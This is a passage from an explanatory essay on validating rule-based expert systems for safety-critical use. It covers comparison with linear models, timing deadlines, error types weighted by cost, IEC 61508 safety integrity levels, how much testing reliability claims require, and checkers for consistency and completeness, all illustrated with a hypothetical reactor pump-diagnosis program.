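Expert performance can also be too low a standard. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared expert judgement with linear models, which multiply each piece of information by a fixed weight and add up the results. Rushby reports Dawes and Corrigan's figures for predicting the grade averages of students at the University of Oregon. The human judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.37 with the real grades, where 1 would be perfect and 0 would be useless. Linear models fitted to imitate the judges did better than the judges, at 0.43. Models with random weights reached 0.51, those with equal weights 0.60, and those with weights fitted to the actual grades 0.69.

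The success of random weights is less surprising given that people had already chosen which information to use and coded it so that higher values pointed to better grades. Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that experts are good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the doctors' coded observations did.

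Rushby concludes that a complex knowledge-based system is worth having only if it clearly outperforms a simple linear model, so testers can use such a model to set the minimum for desired competency. For the pump program, the linear model might award one point each for low pressure, low current and crackling, and warn of gas at two points. If the program's three rules and their certainty factors do no better on real incidents, the owners could use the linear model instead.

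Linear models work best when a rise in each input is always a good sign or always a bad one, whatever the other inputs show. This is often not the case in machinery. A low motor current is a bad sign when a pump should be running at full speed, but it is normal when the pump should be running slowly, and then a high current is the bad sign. Two rules can capture this, but a formula that gives current a single fixed weight cannot. The comparison should include such cases because one would expect a rule base to outperform a linear model on them.

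### Answering in time

Rushby lists processing rate among the service requirements. O'Keefe and O'Leary treat slow response as a usability problem, separate from whether the system's decisions are valid. Separating the two is reasonable for a program that gives tax advice, but if the pump program controls the reactor's feed valve, a correct diagnosis that comes too late is as bad as a wrong one.

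The plant determines how quickly the program must reach a conclusion. Suppose a reactor becomes dangerous 90 seconds after cooling fails, the instruments take 5 seconds to register the failure, and the valve takes 20 seconds to close. The program then has 65 seconds. Johnson was concerned with aircraft systems whose deadlines were only a few milliseconds.

She warned that adding knowledge to a system can make its search time grow exponentially. Suppose the pump program now has many rules and chains backward from "the reactor is about to lose its cooling". Three rules support each conclusion, and each rule has two conditions, so the engine must answer six questions for each conclusion, and each of those may lead to six more. Six levels of rules can produce about 56,000 questions. At a millisecond each, the engine needs 56 seconds and just meets the deadline. A seventh level brings the total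 to about 336,000 questions, which take more than five and a half minutes. A computer ten times as fast could finish seven levels in time, but not eight.

This is the worst case, and the engine would rarely have to ask every question. Johnson expected worst-case analysis to be too conservative for many systems. She suggested showing instead that the probability of missing a deadline is low enough to meet the system's reliability requirement. But this probability depends on the situation. In an emergency, many readings may become abnormal at once and make more rules apply, so the search could be slowest when the deadline matters. Average times from normal operation would then be misleading.

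The program's speed depends on its knowledge base as well as on the hardware and the reasoning algorithm, so a rule that improves the diagnosis may make the program miss its deadline. Engineers need to repeat the timing analysis whenever they add knowledge. They can also require the valve to close if the program has reached no conclusion after 65 seconds, which turns a late answer into a false alarm.

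### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

Even a system that responds promptly and matches the experts' average score may be unsafe, because an average does not show which errors are dangerous. O'Keefe and O'Leary call figures such as "90% correct" meaningless, since they depend on which cases the testers chose. Their example is a program that predicts bankruptcy. When they wrote, roughly 3–5% of American firms went bankrupt each year, so a program that declared every firm sound would have been useless despite being about 96% accurate.

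The same thing can happen with the pump. Suppose engineers test two programs on 1,000 recorded episodes, 40 of which were real cooling failures.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling failures missed, out of 40 | 2 | 25 |
| False alarms, out of 960 normal episodes | 28 | 5 |
| Total errors | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 97% |

If a false alarm costs one unit of lost production and a missed failure costs 1,000, Program A's errors cost 2,028 units and Program B's cost 25,005, about twelve times as much. The figure of 1,000 is invented, but A does less harm as long as a missed failure is worse than a false alarm, because both programs make 30 errors and fewer of A's are missed failures.

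If the program only displays a message, false alarms matter because they can teach operators to ignore warnings, and 28 of Program A's 66 warnings are false. Even so, operators would have to ignore about 60% of A's correct warnings before they missed as many failures as they would by obeying every warning from B.

Depending on the test cases, accuracy may or may not show the difference between the programs. If half the episodes were real failures and each program kept the same error rates, A would be 96% accurate and B only 68%.

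In MYCIN's evaluation, Yu and colleagues also counted how often each prescriber failed to treat an organism that the drugs of the time could have treated. The highest-rated of the five specialists, at 62.5%, missed such an organism in one case. The lowest-rated, at 42.5%, never missed one, and neither did MYCIN. The physicians who had treated the patients never missed one either, but they often gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. Ten cases are too few to rank anyone by a single miss, but they do show that approval by other experts and protection from the worst outcome are different measurements.

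The objection therefore rules out average accuracy as a safety standard, but testers can still compare the program with experts on each kind of error separately. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest something close to this for systems with a few possible outcomes. It may be tolerable for such a system to mistake one category for a similar one, while another confusion must never happen. They accept that the tolerable risk also depends on who did the job before. R1, a program that configured computer orders, could make a fair number of mistakes because the people who did the job before it had done poorly. They say the risk to the user of a medical system must be virtually zero, which they admit is very difficult to show.

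Requiring the program to match the experts on every kind of error could still be too strict or too lenient. It may be too strict if no experienced operator works at night, because a program slightly worse than one could make the plant safer. It may be too lenient if people tolerate fewer deaths from a machine than from a person, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest they may for road vehicles. The owners cannot require the pump program to catch every cooling failure, because worn sensors and unfamiliar faults will sometimes make it miss some. Its minimum competency therefore has to include a limit on how often it may miss one. Program A's two misses in 40 would exceed any limit that the owners of a dangerous reactor ought to accept.

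## How rarely it may fail

The limit on missed cooling failures must be based on the accident rate that people will accept. Suppose the plant's cooling fails about once in five years, every missed failure wrecks the reactor, and the public will tolerate this no more than once in 10,000 years. If the pump program closes the feed valve itself and nothing else protects the reactor, it may miss at most one cooling failure in 2,000. Program A missed two in 40, which is about a hundred times too often.

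### One catastrophe in a billion flying hours

The best-known target of this kind comes from civil aviation, which allows any one failure that would destroy an aircraft no more than once in a billion flying hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, a paper written in 2000, explains how European certification guidance arrived at this number. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident per million flying hours. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, and human error, severe weather and other factors caused the rest. The guidance assumed that a new type of aircraft has about a hundred different system failures that could each cause an accident, and it divided the allowance equally among them:

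(10⁻⁶ × 10%) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flying hour

An aircraft that meets this target for every such failure should be no more dangerous than the types already in service. The figure of one hundred is an assumption. If a design had a thousand such failures, the target for each would be 10⁻¹⁰ by the same reasoning.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach about the same number by a different argument. They say that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure during the working life of all aircraft of one type. A modern type makes 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the rate has to be around one in a billion hours or lower. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meets this target, a given catastrophic failure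 has about a one in ten chance of happening in 30 years. They consider the target reasonable because an aircraft has many critical systems.

They also note that the requirement, as usually quoted, excluded software faults. They argue that software should instead have a numerical target wherever engineers set one for everything else.

### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, many industries take their targets from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades each safety function at one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year ("low demand"), the measure of failure is the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function needed more often or all the time, the measure is the number of dangerous failures per hour.

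| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The hourly figures come from Ladkin (2008), *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, and the low-demand probabilities come from a document by the equipment manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. The risk reduction factors come from an overview by the standard's publisher, IEC (2022). They are the reciprocals of the low-demand probabilities, so the IEC and Pepperl+Fuchs figures agree. The certification firm Intertek (2026) still describes the same two measures.

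The low-demand and hourly columns look very different but describe similar performance. Engineers often round a year to 10,000 hours. If a plant needs a function once a year and the function fails one time in ten, it will fail about once in ten years, or once in 100,000 hours. The upper limit of SIL 1 is one failure in ten demands in the low-demand column and one failure in 100,000 hours in the hourly column.

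A SIL applies to a safety function, so the pump program as a whole doesn't have one. The function "close the feed valve when cooling fails" is allowed to miss one cooling failure in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. If the owners add a separate device that shuts the reactor down at high temperature and works nine times in ten, the program is allowed to miss one in 200, and SIL 2 is enough. This holds only if the device is no more likely to fail when the program fails than at other times.

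Ladkin dislikes the SIL bands and repeats an objection by the software engineer Martyn Thomas. A function allowed one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours has no SIL, Thomas objects, although that rate may matter a great deal and be hard to achieve. The standard also does not let anyone claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, however good the evidence.

### Wrong answers and dangerous failures

Only dangerous failures count towards a SIL. These are failures that could leave the safety system in a hazardous state or unable to do its job. For the pump program, a missed cooling failure counts, but a false alarm does not.

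Accuracy combines missed failures and false alarms, so it does not convert into a SIL. Of the two programs with 97% accuracy, A missed 5% of the cooling failures, which at face value falls in the SIL 1 band, and B missed 62.5%, which is too high for any SIL. Even A's result is weak evidence for SIL 1, because a program that misses 15% of cooling failures in the long run would miss two or fewer out of 40 about one time in twenty.

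Accuracy also does not show how errors are spread over time. Suppose the program makes a new diagnosis every second and 3% of its diagnoses are wrong, which makes 108 wrong diagnoses an hour. If a flickering meter causes the errors, the next reading, a second later, usually corrects them, and the program has 65 seconds to close the valve. But a sheared coupling may cause the program to repeat the same wrong diagnosis for all 65 seconds.

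When a program can cause deaths through either of two errors, such as classifying a friendly aircraft as hostile or a hostile one as friendly, an assessor would have to count both and estimate how often each leads to harm.

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, show how an assessor might divide up the allowed failure probability for a program that sorts objects into "left" and "right", when only one of the two possible mistakes is dangerous. A low-demand SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten. They assign half of this probability to the hardware and half to the program. They then split the program's 0.05 into 0.025 for the dangerous mistake and 0.025 for the risk of misestimating its probability from a limited sample. They call the example academic because it assumes that the statistical form of the data is already known. For real data,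 they say, assessors have to weight errors by importance, which may be difficult.

### How many clean tests a target needs

Suppose a program fails dangerously on a fraction p of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the plant needs it to act. The chance that it passes N independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Testers who want to claim, with confidence C, that the true failure probability is no higher than p need enough tests that a program this bad would rarely pass them all. They need the smallest N for which

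(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 1 − C

At 99% confidence, N is about 4.6 divided by p.

| Claimed failure probability | Clean tests needed (99% confidence) | Low-demand band with this upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 44 | SIL 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 459 | SIL 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | SIL 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | SIL 4 |

The 99% means that a program with a failure probability of p would fail at least one of the N tests 99 times out of 100. It is not the probability that the program is good.

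Small trials are weak evidence that a system rarely fails. MYCIN left no treatable organism untreated in its ten meningitis cases, but with so few cases we can conclude with 99% confidence only that it would leave one untreated in fewer than about 37% of similar cases.

Testers can sometimes run the larger numbers of tests. If a simulated cooling failure takes five minutes, one computer can run 4,603 of them in 16 days and 46,050 in 160 days. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, acknowledges this exception to its title. They calculated that testers could expect to need about 16 days to support even an aviation-style target if a system receives only one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They thought few real-time systems could be tested this quickly, because systems that receive inputs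 less often usually take longer to process each one, and somebody also has to judge whether each answer is right.

A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so its testers cannot shorten the tests by skipping quiet periods between demands. To support a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours with 99% confidence, they need about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is more than 500,000 years.

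Other authors give different figures because they use different criteria. Butler and Finelli get 1.1 million years because they allow one failure in a billion ten-hour flights and calculate the average wait for the first failure. Bloomfield and Rushby get about 115,000 years because they require only an even chance that, after a billion hours without failure, the next billion will also be failure-free. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, Butler and Finelli's figure is still 114 years.

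Ladkin takes the two 1993 papers to show that statistical testing cannot support any failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testing alone could then not establish any SIL in the hourly column. This limit seems slightly too pessimistic, since Ladkin also describes running 4,000 copies of a chip for about three months. If none failed, those nearly nine million hours would support a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided the copies received different inputs. A program could be tested in the same way by running many copies on simulated plants. But the supported rate would still be about 500 times higher than the aviation target.

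### What the calculation assumes

The formula works only if the tests are independent, resemble real demands in the proportions in which those occur, and are all run on the same unchanged program. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the testers must judge every result correctly and that nothing must build up inside the system over time.

Realistic demands are hard to arrange. Suppose sheared couplings cause one in 200 of the plant's cooling failures and the program misses all of them, so its true failure probability is at least 1 in 200. If the engineer who wrote the rules and the engineer who built the simulator both forgot about couplings, even random sampling will never produce the fault. The program can then pass all 4,603 tests, and the testers will claim a failure probability at least five times lower than the true one.

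Every edit to the knowledge base breaks the assumption that the program is unchanged. Suppose operators complain about false alarms, and the engineer adds a rule that low motor current during start-up is evidence against gas. The false alarms stop, but the system also fails to warn operators when gas really does collect during start-up. The old test results don't cover this failure, because the tests were run without the new rule. Conventional software has the same problem, but people often choose a rule base because it is easy to revise.

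An edit can also change the demands. If the new rule makes the program ask operators about crackling at a different moment, they may give different answers. The tests are no longer independent if the program carries conclusions from one case into the next, or if the engineer adjusts the rules until they pass a fixed set of tests. Testers should draw new random cases after each edit. Automated simulation makes this practical for a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000, but if experts have to judge each answer, testing thousands of new cases after every edit is not feasible.

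Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems. IEC's overview reports that faulty specifications were the main cause of 44% of them, and changes made after the system entered service were the main cause of 20%. The sample is small and the systems were not necessarily knowledge-based, but rapid prototyping typically involves both frequent changes and missing specifications.

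### Finding faults and fixing them

When a program fails a test, developers usually fix the fault and continue testing. Statisticians have built "reliability growth models" that predict the repaired program's reliability from the times between failures. Littlewood and Strigini consider these models accurate in many cases, but only for modest reliability targets.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the limit with a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the average interval that the model then predicted between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000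 years of operation. Even one such fault, if its effect were catastrophic, would produce a failure rate more than 20 times the aviation target.

As testers removed six bugs from one program, its probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend. If it continued, the program would reach the aviation target after testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

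Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that every fix works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without a failure. An edit to the pump program that corrects a wrong diagnosis counts as a fix.

### Starting with some confidence

These numbers are for testers who know only the program's test results, but an assessor usually also knows how the developers built and checked it. Bloomfield and Rushby use this knowledge in a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor estimates the probability that the program has no faults, then makes the most pessimistic assumption about what happens if it has some. Bloomfield and Rushby say that if the assessor is 95% confident that the program has no faults, and it has run for n hours without failing, it will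 probably run for another 10n hours without failing.

The result depends mostly on the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the program has no faults. If that confidence is 95%, then after n hours of testing without failure, the probability that the next 10n hours will also be free of failures is about 96% in the worst case. The assessor could have claimed 95% before any testing, because a program without faults never fails. If the initial confidence is 50%, the same tests support a worst-case probability of only about 60%.

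Ladkin attributes a similar objection to Littlewood and Strigini. Testers who want to confirm a failure rate below one in a million hours need a very good reason to believe in that rate beforehand, and Ladkin asks why they would do all the testing if they already have one. One answer is that tests can still show that the reason was wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the required testing further with what they call bootstrapping. The owners of a new system initially need confidence only in its first year, when few copies are in use. If that year amounts to 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing are enough. A year without failures then supports the claim for the following year. Koopman objects that this exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but consider it ethical because the estimated risk is acceptable in every year.

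The pump program gains experience more slowly than a fleet of aircraft because cooling fails only once in five years. After a decade, its owners will have seen about two real demands.

More fundamentally, the method depends on a real chance that the program has no faults. This is plausible for a program like the air-load checker, which does simple arithmetic and has a precise specification, but hard to believe of a rule base for diagnosis. The engineer who gave rule 1 a certainty of 0.7 was admitting that it has exceptions, and without a specification nobody can say what a fault-free rule base would be. The Bayesian replies therefore help with minimum competency, where engineers can state and check a safety property, but help little with the expert part of the task.

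Engineers disagree about whether to keep numerical targets that nobody can demonstrate. Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up such claims. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, which sits awkwardly with another part that says very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers who can measure reliability but only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk, though he thinks measurement is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore's position fits the arithmetic best. The owners of the pump program can test a claim of one missed failure in 1,000, and it would be a mistake to skip that test just because nobody can test a claim of one in a billion.

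### Harper's objections to the target

Harper doubts that the aviation target suits a program that makes its own decisions. The derivation counts only accidents caused by faults inside the aircraft's systems and attributes everything that goes wrong between the aircraft and its surroundings to people, weather and other factors. It therefore assumes that a pilot handles the surroundings and that the systems only carry out the pilot's commands. That assumption was fair for hydraulic and mechanical controls. But if a program chooses the route, some accidents once recorded as pilot error become system failures, and the "10% caused by systems" no longer covers the same set of accidents.

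Harper is right about the derivation, but the number changes less than one might expect. Suppose a program takes over everything the pilot does, and the authorities allow it the whole accident rate of one per million hours. Dividing that rate among a hundred failures gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is only ten times looser and still far beyond testing. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument also reaches 10⁻⁹ without reference to who controls the aircraft. Harper's point is a stronger objection to the definition of a failure. A route planner could run for a billion hours without an internal fault and still send aircraft between merging storms, so the target protects passengers only if a bad decision counts as a failure.

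Harper also argues that the environment limits how safe any system can be. A strong enough disturbance can cause an accident even if the system makes a reasonable decision, and he interprets an airliner's 1993 overrun at Warsaw this way. He suggests that it may not be worth reducing a system's internal failure rate below about 10% of the rate at which the environment alone causes accidents.

Suppose the environment causes one accident in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). If engineers reduce the internal failure rate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸, the total falls from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Another tenfold reduction, to 10⁻⁹, lowers that total by only about 8%.

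This arithmetic treats internal failures and disturbances as unrelated. They probably aren't, because unusual weather produces unusual inputs, and Littlewood and Strigini say that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events. A program may be most likely to fail in a storm, when the crew has the least room to recover. Its internal failure rate could then average 10⁻⁸ but be much higher in bad weather. Engineers also need to know the rate of accidents caused by the environment before they can accept an internal failure rate one tenth as high. Harper proposed to estimate the environmental rate from historical records of how often disturbances of each size occur, but he had not yet done so.

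The limit can also change, because part of what looks like environmental risk depends on the system's knowledge. The same storm is less dangerous to an aircraft whose planner diverts early. An assessor should count a sheared coupling as a failure of the pump program, because an engineer could have written a rule for it, even if the developers call it an environmental disturbance and leave it out of their failure rate.

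## Consistency and completeness of a knowledge base

Some faults in the pump's rule base can be detected without a specification, even though nobody can say what a fault-free rule base would be. If one rule concludes from a low current that there is gas in the pump, and another concludes from the same reading that there is none, a program can detect the contradiction without any information about pumps. Such a contradiction is an anomaly, a feature of a knowledge base that suggests an error but does not prove one. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) treats anomalies as symptoms and leaves the designer to find the cause. For instance, a rule may look redundant only because somebody left a condition out of another rule, which now covers more cases than it should.

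The table gives an example of each main type. The arrow means "if ... then", and the examples leave out certainty factors.

| Anomaly | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A rule adds nothing to what the others conclude | crackling → gas; gas → cooling loss; crackling → cooling loss |
| Conflict | Two rules draw opposite conclusions from the same conditions | low current → gas; low current → no gas |
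| Subsumption | One rule is a narrower version of another | low current → gas; low current and crackling → gas |
| Cycle | Rules lead back to their own conditions | gas → low pressure; low pressure → gas |
| Unreachable conclusion | No other rule uses the conclusion, and the program does not report it | crackling → worn bearing |
| Dead end | A rule needs a fact that no rule, instrument or person can supply | cracked seal → gas |
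| Missing rule | Some possible inputs lead to no conclusion | fast motor → high flow; slow motor → low flow; nothing for medium speed |

*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) counts redundancy, conflict, subsumption and cycles as consistency problems, and unreachable conclusions, dead ends and values that no rule covers as completeness problems.

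Whether a rule is missing depends on what it means when the program reaches no conclusion. The three pump rules conclude nothing when every reading is normal. By Preece and colleagues' definition this is a gap, because a possible set of inputs leads to no final conclusion. The engineer may have meant the absence of a conclusion to indicate that the cooling is safe. If so, she should write a rule for it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the pump is healthy or she forgot to cover that combination of readings.

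### Comparing rules in pairs and tables

ONCOCIN was an expert system that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. Its rule checker is generally believed to be the first verification tool for a knowledge-based system, according to Preece in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, explain that the checker first grouped all the rules that set the same item in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one drug combination. For each group, it built a table of all the combinations of values for the items in the rules' conditions. It then looked for combinations to which either several rules or no rules applied.

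In one example, a program checked the rules for setting the dose of the drug Cytoxan. The dose depended on three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first treatment cycle, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. The program found two rules that duplicated each other, two that gave different doses for the same combination of answers, and no rule for two of the eight possible combinations. It displayed one of these gaps as a draft rule with the dose left blank, for the cancer specialist to fill in or reject.

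Suwa and colleagues regarded only conflicts as definite errors, and even to identify those, the checker had to account for how the inference engine chose its rules. Rules 76 and 80 gave different doses for the same combination, but the engine tried rule 76, a default, only after the normal rules had failed, so the two rules never conflicted. Duplicates did no harm in ONCOCIN, which stopped at the first rule that succeeded, unless somebody edited one copy but not the other. Duplicates do more harm in a system with certainty factors, because the engine counts the same evidence twice. If the engineer enters the crackling rule twice, the certainty that the reactor is about to lose its cooling rises from 0.62 to 0.71.

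A reported gap can also be a false alarm. A checker that tries every combination of values will report missing rules for impossible cases, such as pregnant men. But one meaningless combination in ONCOCIN was useful, because it led the developers to see that several yes-or-no items were really alternative values of a single item.

The aerospace company Lockheed developed a similar program, CHECK, in the mid-1980s for its own expert system shell. CHECK compared every pair of rules and stored the results in three tables. The first recorded whether their "if" parts were the same, different, overlapping or in conflict, and the second recorded this for their "then" parts. Two rules were redundant if both tables had the entry "same" for that pair. The third recorded which rules' conclusions supplied other rules' conditions, and CHECK searched it for cycles.

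According to Preece and colleagues, CHECK reported a conflict between two rules only if their conditions were identical. It would have missed the conflict between a rule that infers gas from low pressure and low current together and one that excludes gas whenever the current is low. ONCOCIN's checker would have caught this conflict because it also handled cases where one rule's conditions included the other's.

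### A contradiction that no pair contains

Rushby shows with a small example why no comparison of pairs is enough:

1. P or Q → A
2. Q or R → B
3. A → D
4. B → not D

Let P be low pressure, Q low current and R a stationary shaft. Let A be gas in the pump, B a sheared coupling and D advice to vent the pump. Rules 3 and 4 give opposite advice, but for different faults, and each is sensible. No two of the four rules draw opposite conclusions from the same conditions. Yet low current alone satisfies both rules 1 and 2, so the program advises the operator both to vent the pump and not to vent it. Low pressure together with a stationary shaft has the same effect.

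In a 1992 survey, Lydiard expected contradictions that emerge only by deduction to be more troublesome and much more common than direct ones, and wrote that code-checking tools could not find them. This was true of CHECK and ONCOCIN's checker, but Ginsberg had already described a program that could find them, KB-Reducer, in *Knowledge-Base Reduction* (1988).

### Bellman and Walter's method

Two other researchers, Bellman and Walter, worked out a test for a whole set of rules. Rushby found their description hard to follow and restated it in ordinary logic. With the test for gaps included, it has three steps:

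1. For each value that an item can take, join the conditions of all the rules that assign this value with "or". The result is the value's combined condition.
2. For each pair of incompatible values, join their combined conditions with "and". If any inputs can satisfy both at once, the rule base is inconsistent.
3. Join the combined conditions of all the item's values with "or". If any inputs fail to satisfy the result, the rules leave the item without a value for those inputs.

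In the four-rule example, D is true if P or Q holds, and false if Q or R holds. Step 2 checks whether (P or Q) and (Q or R) can both hold. They can if Q is true or if P and R are both true, so the method finds both ways to produce the contradiction.

Bellman and Walter applied the third step to variable 418, which can be high, medium or false. Its value depends on a yes-or-no condition, A, and a numeric variable, 124. The table shows which values of variable 124 lead to each result.

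| Variable 418 | If A is true | If A is false |
|---|---|---|
| High | 35 or more; also above 10 and below 35 | above 20 |
| Medium | never | above 6, up to 20 |
| False | 10 or less | below 6 |

If A is false and variable 124 is exactly 6, no rule applies. Bellman and Walter needed several pages of algebra to reach this result. Rushby entered the combined conditions into EHDM, a verification program from his own laboratory, which failed to prove that they covered every case. When he changed "below 6" to "6 or less", it found a proof in a couple of seconds. The first failure showed that the original conditions missed a case, because EHDM used a complete method for formulas of this kind and would have found a proof if one existed.

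Other methods can easily miss a gap this narrow. If variable 124 is a whole number from 0 to 99 and A is true half the time, a random test will hit the gap about once in 200 tries. But the method only locates the gap; it doesn't determine the correction. Rushby calls "6 or less" a plausible correction, but "6 or more" in the rule for medium would close the gap just as well. Choosing between them requires knowing what variable 418 is for.

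### Consistent in logic, contradictory in use

Logicians call a set of statements consistent if all of them could be true together. That is a weaker property than a safe rule base needs, as Rushby shows with an example from Ginsberg, which can be put in terms of the pump:

- low pressure → gas
- low pressure and motionless shaft → no gas

The two rules are consistent as statements, because both are true whenever the pressure is normal. Together they imply that low pressure and a motionless shaft never occur at the same time. But if the coupling shears and both readings arrive, an inference engine runs both rules and asserts both that there is gas and that there is no gas.

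The useful test therefore looks for possible inputs that lead to conclusions that cannot both hold. Preece and colleagues call such a conflict "ambivalence", and their definition requires people to list the impossible combinations. EVA, Lockheed's successor to CHECK, could automatically detect that "male" contradicts "not male", but its users had to declare that "male" and "pregnant" are incompatible. A checker for the pump program would not flag rules that set the feed valve to both 20% and 80% open at once, unless somebody had specified that a valve has only one position.

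Engines also differ in how they treat missing information. Many make the closed-world assumption, treating anything they cannot deduce as false. Suppose the engineer restricts the gas diagnosis to cases where the shaft is not motionless. If the shaft sensor is disconnected, an engine that makes this assumption will still diagnose gas, because it has no evidence that the shaft has stopped, while an engine that waits for a reading will not. A check designed for one kind of engine can therefore give the wrong result when the same rules run on another.

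Rushby complained in 1988 that no existing tool rested on a formal definition of consistency or completeness. Preece and colleagues supplied definitions four years later, but only for rules without certainty factors and for engines that never withdraw a conclusion. The pump program uses certainty factors, so these definitions don't cover it. EVA had a limited check for rules with certainties, which could warn, for example, that a program might rate the same risk as high with 80% certainty and low with 90%. Such a result may not always be wrong, because MYCIN's scheme was designed to weigh evidence for and against the same conclusion. Somebody therefore has to decide how much disagreement a checker should allow.

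### What exact checking costs

Preece and colleagues divide the checks into three groups by computing time. The time needed to find dead ends, cycles and unused conclusions grows in proportion to the number of rules. The time needed to compare pairs of rules grows with the square of that number. There are 5,995 pairs among 110 rules and about 600,000 among 1,100. A computer can easily do both kinds of check. The time needed for checks that follow chains of rules can grow exponentially.

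For each conclusion, KB-Reducer computes every minimal set of inputs that leads to it. In the four-rule example, these sets are {P} and {Q} for D, and {Q} and {R} for "not D". It reports a contradiction because {Q} appears in both lists, and a potential one because nothing rules out P and R together. The computation can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Each input may be true, false or absent from a set, so in the worst case 25 inputs can produce 3²⁵ sets, or about 850 billion.

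Ginsberg accepted that any method guaranteed to find every inconsistency must be intractable in the worst case, but found his own, KB-Reducer, feasible on fairly complex real knowledge bases. A rule base reaches the worst case only if its rules distinguish all of the billions of possible situations, and no one writes such a rule base by hand. KB-Reducer took ten hours on a workstation of the time to check a base of 570 rules, and generated 35,000 sets of inputs. Preece reports that Boeing later used an extended version on seven of its systems. None came near the worst case, but the program still needed a great deal of computation, and its developers thought it would be more practical to recheck only part of a rule base at a time.

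Finding missing rules is harder, because the checker has to consider combinations of values that no rule mentions. For one base of 144 rules and 49 items with three possible values each, ONCOCIN's method would have needed a table of 3⁴⁹ combinations, about 2 × 10²³. COVER, a tool that Preece's group developed around 1990, checked the same base with 11,000 combinations, because it tried the smallest ones first and, once it found a gap, skipped every larger combination that contained it. It also combined only items that the existing rules already connected.

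The second shortcut makes the checker rely on the rules it is meant to check. If the engineer never connected two items that belong together, COVER may overlook a missing rule that needs both. The original pump rules don't mention the shaft, so the checker won't test whether they cover both a turning and a stopped shaft when pressure and current are low. A full table would omit the shaft too, since its columns come from the rules. Preece considers this a fundamental limit of all such tools, because they inspect only the text of the knowledge base. Other evidence is needed to establish whether the rules are true.

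### What the checks find in practice

ONCOCIN's checker proposed missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked, and it found conflicts and duplicates that usually came from a rule filed under the wrong context. Preece says that COVER found faults in systems from Bell Canada, NASA, 3M and the British health services. The simplest checks, for problems such as dead ends and uncovered values, detected the highest percentage of faults, so developers should run them first and often. These figures cover only the faults that people could find and confirm, so contradictions across chains may still be common or harmful.

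Rushby suggests that the tools' success may only show how unstructured and unreliable rule bases are, though supporters took it as proof that the tools worked. He asks how many deeper problems remain if such crude tools find so many shallow ones.

As some evidence for this view, he cites a study by Pearce of two expert systems that diagnosed faults in a satellite's electrical power supply. People had written the first system's rules by hand, while a program had generated the second's from a qualitative model, which describes without exact numbers how the parts of the power supply affect each other. Both systems went through KIC, a rule checker comparable to CHECK, and then had to diagnose faults from a simulator of the satellite.

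| | Written by hand | Generated from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 110 | 75 |
| Problems found by the checker | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated faults diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Development time | – | half that of the other system |

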